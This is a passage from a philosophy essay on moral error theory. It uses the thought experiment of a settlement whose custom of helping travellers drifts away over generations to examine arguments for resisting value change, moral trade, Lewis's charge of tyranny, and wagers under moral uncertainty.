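Dines thinks these difficulties count against error theory itself. A replacement for a moral concept has to resemble the old one closely enough to serve the same purpose. But if it does serve that purpose, it is hard to see why it isn't the same concept with a mistake removed. People corrected the concept of motion in this way when they stopped thinking of motion as absolute. So it becomes harder to argue that the original was beyond repair as the replacement works better.

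His main argument, the objection from loss, is directed at universal moral error theory, on which all moral claims are untrue. He has no quarrel with local error theories, which reject only part of morality, such as moral rights. What he calls the ethical project is the practice of often giving great weight to the ethical point of view when one's decisions affect other people. The argument runs:

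1. If universal moral error theory is true, then it is not the case that, for most of us, engaging in the ethical project is both possible and overwhelmingly important.
2. For most of us, it is both possible and overwhelmingly important.
3. So universal moral error theory is not true.

Dines supports the first premise with the example of a mother who can't accept that her son is a murderer, though the evidence has proved it. She may spend the rest of her life trying to establish his innocence, but she can't succeed. If the ethical project required categorical reasons, and there were none, we would all be in her position, unable to bring ourselves to give the project up but also unable to succeed in it.

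Dines defends the second premise by arguing that the project doesn't require categorical reasons, only a modest notion of obligation that he takes from Bernard Williams. People need to be able to rely on others not to kill them and, to some extent, not to lie to them, so an ethical life encourages everyone to give such considerations high priority. To show that this notion is sufficient, Dines sets out to settle a real dispute about the US death penalty without appealing to anything stronger. He compares this to climbing a hill in skate shoes to refute someone who thinks that nobody can climb it without hiking boots.

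An error theorist could accept that we are all in the mother's position. Dines finds this deeply implausible, but that alone doesn't refute it. A better reply for the error theorist is that Williams's modest obligations aren't moral obligations. Joyce thinks that a demand isn't moral unless it applies whatever a person wants, so he could say that Dines is defending something other than morality. The dispute then depends on how much a concept can change before it becomes a different one, and there may be no answer, as David Lewis suspected of a similar question about value.

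Dines relies on the principle that no error theory can succeed against a concept that a rationally indispensable project requires. A conservationist can deny this principle, because she thinks people engage in the project successfully by means of false beliefs. Jaquet's example of arithmetic suggests that a practice may be indispensable even if all its claims are false. The conservationist agrees with Dines that we can't do without ethics, but doesn't accept that this shows any moral claim to be true.

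Dines is concerned with the loss of ethical discourse, not of any particular set of values. If the members of generation 455 keep their promises, share their harvests and argue about what they owe each other, they are engaged in the ethical project as he defines it, even though they leave travellers by the road. If his objection succeeds, some moral claims may be true after all, and the founders could try to show that their descendants are wronging the travellers. But they would need an argument about travellers in particular, because the later settlement still practises ethics.

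## The practical case for resisting value change

A founder who wants to save the custom of helping travellers doesn't have to refute error theory before she acts. She can argue from what she wants:

1. I want travellers to get help in the distant future.
2. The drift makes it less likely that they will.
3. I can slow the drift or stop it.
4. This would cost me less than I am willing to pay.
5. So resisting the drift would serve what I want.

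No step in the argument ascribes a moral property to anything. Even Streumer, who thinks all normative judgments are untrue, could accept the conclusion, and Joyce would also allow her to say that she has a reason to resist. But the premises are ordinary claims about her and the settlement, and any of them could be false.

### Who wants the custom to last, and for how long it will matter

Only 600 of the 1,000 founders want travellers to get help in the distant future whatever people then want. Lock-in with willing descendants would also satisfy the 300 who want it only if those people do, but a conditional preference doesn't by itself give anyone a motive to bring about its condition. For example, a farmer may hope that his daughter will take over the farm if she wants to, but that hope alone gives him no motive to make her want to. So successful resistance would satisfy 900 founders, but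 only 600 have a motive to attempt it.

The drift matters to the 600 only if travellers still need help from members. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance that something makes the custom pointless for good, such as a hospital in the neighbouring town or a new road that takes the travellers elsewhere. The chance that the custom still has a point after n generations is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% at the halfway mark and 1% in generation 455.

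The drift's expected reduction in a traveller's chance of getting help he needs is the fall in the share of helpers multiplied by the chance that the custom still serves a purpose. In generation 50, this is about 1 percentage point, because few helpers have gone. It peaks at about 5 points near generation 230, then falls back to 1 point by generation 455, because by then the custom has probably lost its purpose. A founder who thinks this way has more to gain from slowing the drift over the first few thousand years than from a charter meant to last forever.

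### What it costs to stay a helper

She would not stop the drift by remaining a helper herself and raising her children to be helpers, because every helper in the settlement already does this and the drift happens anyway. If a family line of helpers and a line of non-helpers start at the same size, the helpers' line is 13% as large as the other after 100 generations, 1% after 227, and about 0.01% after 455. Her persistence gets some travellers helped, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage that causes the decline.

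Compensating helpers from a shared fund would stop the drift, but the amount each member contributes depends on when the founders start the fund. Suppose that helping takes two days' work in a lifetime, and that this alone explains why helpers leave fewer successors. If every member pays into a fund that gives each helper two days' wages, each member contributes two days' wages multiplied by the share of members who help. That is 1.98 days' wages in generation 0, one day's wages when half the members help, and about ten minutes' wages in generation 455.

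Stopping the drift is therefore cheapest when the fewest helpers are left. But the founders have the best chance of setting up the fund in generation 0, before anybody is likely to have noticed the drift. At that point the fund hardly changes anything for the helpers, who pay in 1.98 days' wages and get two back. The new burden falls on the ten non-helpers, who have no motive to pay unless they care about travellers or their neighbours penalise them for refusing. Ten people can't easily hold out against 990. By the halfway mark, the non-helpers are half the settlement and can vote the fund down.

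The fund ends competition between members but not with outsiders. Suppose a neighbouring settlement of the same size doesn't have this custom and therefore grows 2% faster each generation. After about 228 generations, its people outnumber the founders' descendants by 100 to 1. A founder who cares only about her own road can accept this as long as the neighbours don't take over the road. If she cares about travellers everywhere, she has to persuade the neighbours to share the cost too, and then the settlements beyond them.

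Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether people will ever bring about a nearly ideal future, lists this sort of competition among the main obstacles. Evolutionary forces may determine the outcome even if nearly everyone holds the same moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that selection can favor people who care about later generations as much as their own. Such people tend to save more and may choose to have more children, so in the long run they could own more and outnumber the rest. The founders could use this advantage by leaving land whose rent pays the helpers. But patient people can have any aim, including building racecourses. The land also needs trustees, and after 227 generations most potential trustees are non-helpers.

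The premise that saving a custom would take less than I am willing to give has a further difficulty, because it concerns only my own contribution. Suppose a lasting fund would take a month's work from each of the 600 founders, and each would give five months' work to save the custom. They would all gain if everyone contributed. But if one founder's month adds only a six-hundredth of the result, it is worth about a quarter of a day's work to her, and she does better to keep her month and hope that the others give theirs. Mackie's two soldiers had the same problem. The premise is true of the 600 as a group but false of each founder separately, so the argument works best in the plural, as the claim that we want this, we can do it, and it would take less than we are willing to give. The founders then need an agreement that each will keep as long as the others do, and some way of checking who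 has contributed.

### What the argument leaves out, and what people can still bargain over

The argument doesn't imply that anyone owes help to posterity. The 100 founders who don't care about distant travellers aren't neglecting a duty by keeping their month's work for themselves, and the other founders can only try to interest them or make them an offer.

The argument also gives the founders no authority over people who want something else. If a successor asks why their wishes should bind him, they can answer only that they wanted the custom and arranged things to preserve it. The argument doesn't show that resisters are right and successors wrong, either. The symmetry between drift and lock-in applies here too, since a later member who wants a life free of other people's troubles can argue in the same five steps that he should dissolve the fund, and his argument may be just as sound.

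People who don't accept one another's aims can still make deals. Forethought discusses exchanges in which each side gets more of what it values, which philosophers call moral trade. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Likewise, helpers could work on a racecourse for two days if the racing enthusiasts paid into the fund in return.

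The gains tend to be largest when the two sides care about different things. Two people who worship different gods may have little to offer each other, though each could make a good deal with an environmentalist. So the helpers may find the racing enthusiasts easier to deal with than a sect that cares just as much about travellers but insists on treating broken legs with prayer.

The founders can't make a deal with generation 455, but a bequest would come close. They could leave land to whichever descendants keep stopping for travellers, and later people who don't mind the effort may decide the rent is worth it. But somebody alive at the time has to withhold the rent from those who walk past. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the founders' problem, but they would also work for anyone who wanted to lock in a duty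 to walk past.

Bargaining also makes people who care about others vulnerable to extortion. In the essay's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her what she wants. A non-helper could similarly threaten to injure travellers unless the helpers pay him, and the threat works only because they care. An error theorist can't call the threat wrong, but she can point out that nearly everyone cares about something an extortioner could threaten, so non-helpers also have a motive to support a rule against threats. Forethought is not sure that everyone would agree to such a rule, or that it would last.

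### Whether later people would come round by reflecting

Forethought argues that without a moral truth, there is little reason to expect different people to converge on the same values. If so, founders can't assume that resistance is unnecessary because later people would return to their values after enough thought. A moral realist, by contrast, can hope that the truth will eventually attract anyone who looks for it.

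Some of the agreement about values among people today is superficial. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The essay suggests that people today have done so little moral reflection that they are still within the ten metres. They also agree about things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may end when everyone has plenty of both.

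Even people who reach the same theory might want different futures. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or machine could produce those experiences most efficiently. If no fact about value settles these questions, they are very unlikely to give identical answers. They could also reflect in different ways, with one trusting her intuitions about particular cases and the other preferring simple principles. Correcting their factual mistakes and contradictions would not make them choose the same method.

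Moorhouse and MacAskill develop this argument assuming subjectivism rather than error theory. On the simplest version they consider, one outcome is morally better than another for you if you prefer it, and on more refined versions, if an idealised version of you would prefer it. Moral claims can then be true. An error theorist denies this, so she can't ask whether later people will converge on the *correct* view, even if "correct" means correct by her own standards. But she can accept the prediction that people with different starting points and methods will reach different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that readers who find moral realism confused should think in terms of such predictions.

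The prediction matters to founders who would accept the loss of the custom if their descendants had good enough grounds. The result of letting descendants "think it over and decide" depends on who does the thinking and how, so a founder who proposes this is less neutral than she may think. In the settlement, the drift involves no thinking. The essay treats such evolutionary pressure as a separate obstacle that could defeat people's shared aims even if moral realism were true.

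### Whether shaping descendants is mere power

If founders can't count on reflection, they have to influence their descendants' values on purpose. C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people who do this without believing in objective value are tyrants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in *On the abolition of man*.

Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that cultures everywhere had recognised it. He imagined a future generation of "conditioners" who could decide what all later people will value. Teachers who believe in the Tao pass on a standard that binds them as well as their pupils, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners recognise no such standard, and Lewis compared them to poultry-keepers, who make birds one way or another for purposes the birds know nothing about. In his example, a Roman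 father teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. The father is sharing what he takes to be the truth if he believes this himself, but his teaching is propaganda if he only finds it useful for his son to believe it.

Some error theorists closely resemble the second father. A founder who thinks there are no duties might teach her children that they have a duty to help, because believing it will lead them to help travellers. Conservationism may call for exactly this, and fictionalism comes close if she never tells the children that the duty is a fiction. She could avoid deceiving them by showing them what it is like to lie injured on the road and saying that she hopes they will care. Lewis would still object that her teaching is based only on her own wish.

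Carlsmith first observes that even if Lewis were right, this would be an unwelcome consequence of there being no objective value, not evidence that there is any. He also thinks that Lewis fails to distinguish several ways of exercising power. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will want only to make paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to exist. Doing so determines what the new person values, but it doesn't make anyone give up values they already have, as breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain would.

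Carlsmith denies that Bob is a slave just because you decided in advance what he would want, as Lewis might argue. Suppose you give Bob a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, knowing that he will choose joy. He can think about it for as long as he likes, and nobody will punish him if he chooses paperclips. He chooses joy because he prefers it. His preferences would have had causes even if no person had shaped them, so if having causes is enough to make people slaves, they would be slaves even without Lewis's conditioners.

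The founders could also leave their descendants' values alone, but then selection or other people would shape those values. Carlsmith sees no reason to treat other people as more legitimate influences than oneself. He doesn't think blind nature is a better guide in principle either, since it also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, though he accepts that stepping back is often wise.

These distinctions help sort the founders' options. The fund works mainly by letting helpers raise as many children as other members do, so it affects who is born, like diverting the boulder. A charter that forces unwilling adults to help is much closer to a cage. Recruiting the children of non-helpers falls somewhere between, and Carlsmith grants that cases like this are difficult. Young children have no settled values to respect, so anyone who raises them has to shape their values to some extent. Carlsmith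 also admits that tyranny is possible without changing anyone's mind. A dictator might fill the future with contented copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

An error theorist can't adopt the whole reply, because Carlsmith goes on to ask which kinds of influence are ethical. He mentions consent, for instance, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his brain directly. An error theorist can share these preferences but can't say that it is *wrong* to ignore them. So she has to concede the part of Lewis's charge that says the founders have power over their descendants but no moral authority to use it. She can add that paying helpers affects people very differently from caging them, and that she cares about the difference, but as an error theorist she can't identify any mistake made by a founder who doesn't care.

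### How far to distrust other people's values

The founders distrust generation 455 because its values differ from theirs. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks where such distrust should stop. He starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that a very powerful AI whose values differed even slightly from ours would probably create a future containing almost nothing we value. The argument seems to apply to humans too. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty, even though the two groups are similar and agree on most everyday questions.

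The same reasoning would lead someone to distrust her own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again. She could trust only her present self. Carlsmith presents this view as where certain premises lead, but he doesn't hold it. He thinks the premises are open to question, and he expects that a great many people would do much better with the future than a paperclip-maker would.

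For a founder, distrust on this scale would be self-defeating. Some of the 600 resisters want descendants with kind motives, while others only want travellers to get splints. If any difference in values rules out an ally, she has no allies, and she can't set up the fund alone. She would do better to ask how much of what she wants another person would bring about. A member of generation 455 who feels nothing for travellers but is willing to give ten minutes' wages to the fund may do more for them than a founder who wants to exclude any helper with impure motives.

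Forethought argues against the further conclusion that, if she can trust nobody else, she should seek as much personal power as she can. Its argument compares the stakes. Suppose that people's values never converge and that you hold a billionth of all power. Forethought estimates that increasing your share a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by your lights, by only about a millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. If there is broad convergence, the future is likely to be far more valuable, and Forethought thinks that a person who devoted her life to improving it could probably achieve more than that without seeking power. So it recommends acting mainly as if values do converge, even though they may not. An error theorist can't use this comparison as it stands if it measures both futures by their moral value. But a well-known argument about error theory itself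 has a similar form.

### Acting as if error theory were false

So far the founder has taken error theory for granted, but she may only think it probable. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that when we decide what to do, we should set aside any theory on which nothing is at stake, however probable it is. Such a theory never favours one option over another, so it can't affect the decision. If a theory implies only that *less* is at stake, we have to weigh its probability against how much depends on our choice if it is true. Ross's argument is about which theories to act on, whereas Kahane's wager was about whether to believe in nihilism.

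Suppose a founder thinks error theory is 70% likely to be true. She gives a 20% chance to the view that the drift is a moral loss of 100 units, and a 10% chance to the view that it is a moral gain of 100. To find the drift's expected value, she multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discusses the general method, which it calls maximising expected choiceworthiness.

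| View | Credence | Value of the drift | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The drift is a moral loss | 0.2 | −100 | −20 |
| The drift is a moral gain | 0.1 | +100 | +10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −10 |

The drift has an expected value of −10, so the wager favours resisting by 10, assuming that resistance works and has no drawbacks. If she becomes nearly certain of error theory, with credences of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the expected value is −1 and the wager still favours resisting. But if she swaps her original credences of 0.2 and 0.1, the expected value becomes +10 and the wager favours letting the drift happen. So the wager gives her a reason to act on her moral views despite error theory, but it gives her a reason to resist only if those views already count against the drift.

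The source of the smaller credences therefore matters. A founder brought up to help strangers will naturally think the drift more likely to be a loss than a gain, and a member of generation 455 will think the opposite, so the same wager can lead them to opposite conclusions. Forethought warns of a similar bias in judging moral progress: our values come from the history we are assessing, so we are likely to approve of where it led. If the founder corrects for her upbringing and assigns 0.15 to both loss and gain, the total is zero.

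An improbable view can also dominate the calculation if the stakes on that view are enormous. Suppose she meets a sect that regards the drift as a loss of a million units, and she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the sect is right. That contributes −100, ten times the total from all her other views. It would be strange to let the sect decide the matter simply because it claims the largest loss.

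### What error theory does to the sum

William MacAskill raised a more basic problem in "The Infectiousness of Nihilism" (2013). The table gives the drift a value of zero if error theory is true, but an error theorist can't call the drift morally neutral, so the entry should be blank. A sum with a missing number has no total, so even a credence of 0.001 in error theory would leave the expected value of the drift undefined, along with that of every possible action. MacAskill also argues that the principle behind Ross's argument conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

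The founder can't avoid the missing number by comparing her options one view at a time. That method would let her resist without calculating a total only if some views favoured resisting and none favoured letting the drift happen, and she gives a credence of 0.1 to the view that the drift is a gain. If she left error theory out and rescaled her credences in the other two views to two thirds and one third, the expected value of the drift would be about −33. But the wager was meant to show that she may leave error theory out, so she can't assume it here.

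Something may still be at stake even if error theory is true. Carlsmith imagines an angel named Martha who offers you a deal. If nihilism is false, she will give you a hundred dollars. If it is true, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. According to the wager, you should take the deal, because the burning happens only if nothing matters. Carlsmith is not at all inclined to accept. Nihilism doesn't require indifference, so someone who believes it can still hate the idea of burning children.

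A defender of the wager can reply that this hatred has no justification if nihilism is true. Carlsmith answers by imagining a court that must decide on the deal. The judge asks representatives of the different theories whether we *should* take it. The nihilist can't say that we shouldn't, because in her world nothing should or shouldn't happen. If the judge asks instead whether anyone *wants* to stop the deal, she will object very strongly. Carlsmith thinks the judge biases the decision by listening only to people who can say "should".

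His main target is a wager on one kind of moral realism, but the objection works even better for moral error theory. Someone who rejects only moral claims can still accept that there are hypothetical reasons and personal losses, so she still has a lot at stake if the theory is true.

The founder can include her preferences in the sum. In the version where the wager goes against her, her credence is 0.1 that the drift is a loss and 0.2 that it is a gain, so letting it happen comes out ahead by 10. Suppose that if error theory is true, she minds the drift enough to count it as a loss of 20 on the same scale. Since her credence in error theory is 0.7, this adds 14 to the case for resisting, which now comes out ahead by 4. Now suppose her credences are instead 0.4 in error theory, 0.2 that the drift is a loss and 0.4 that it is a gain. Before her preference is counted, letting the drift happen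 is ahead by 20. Her preference adds only 8 to the case for resisting, so letting it happen still comes out ahead by 12. In this example, she has a stronger case for resisting when she is more confident that there are no moral truths.

The figure of 20 is the weak point, because there is no agreed way to compare a frustrated preference with a moral loss. Carlsmith suggests asking which bets we would really accept. In one of his cases, a red button saves one life if his opponents' kind of realism is true, and a blue button saves some number of lives if it is false. A founder could ask how many travellers the blue button would have to save before she preferred it. Her answer might depend on whether she is thinking about the theory or about the travellers.
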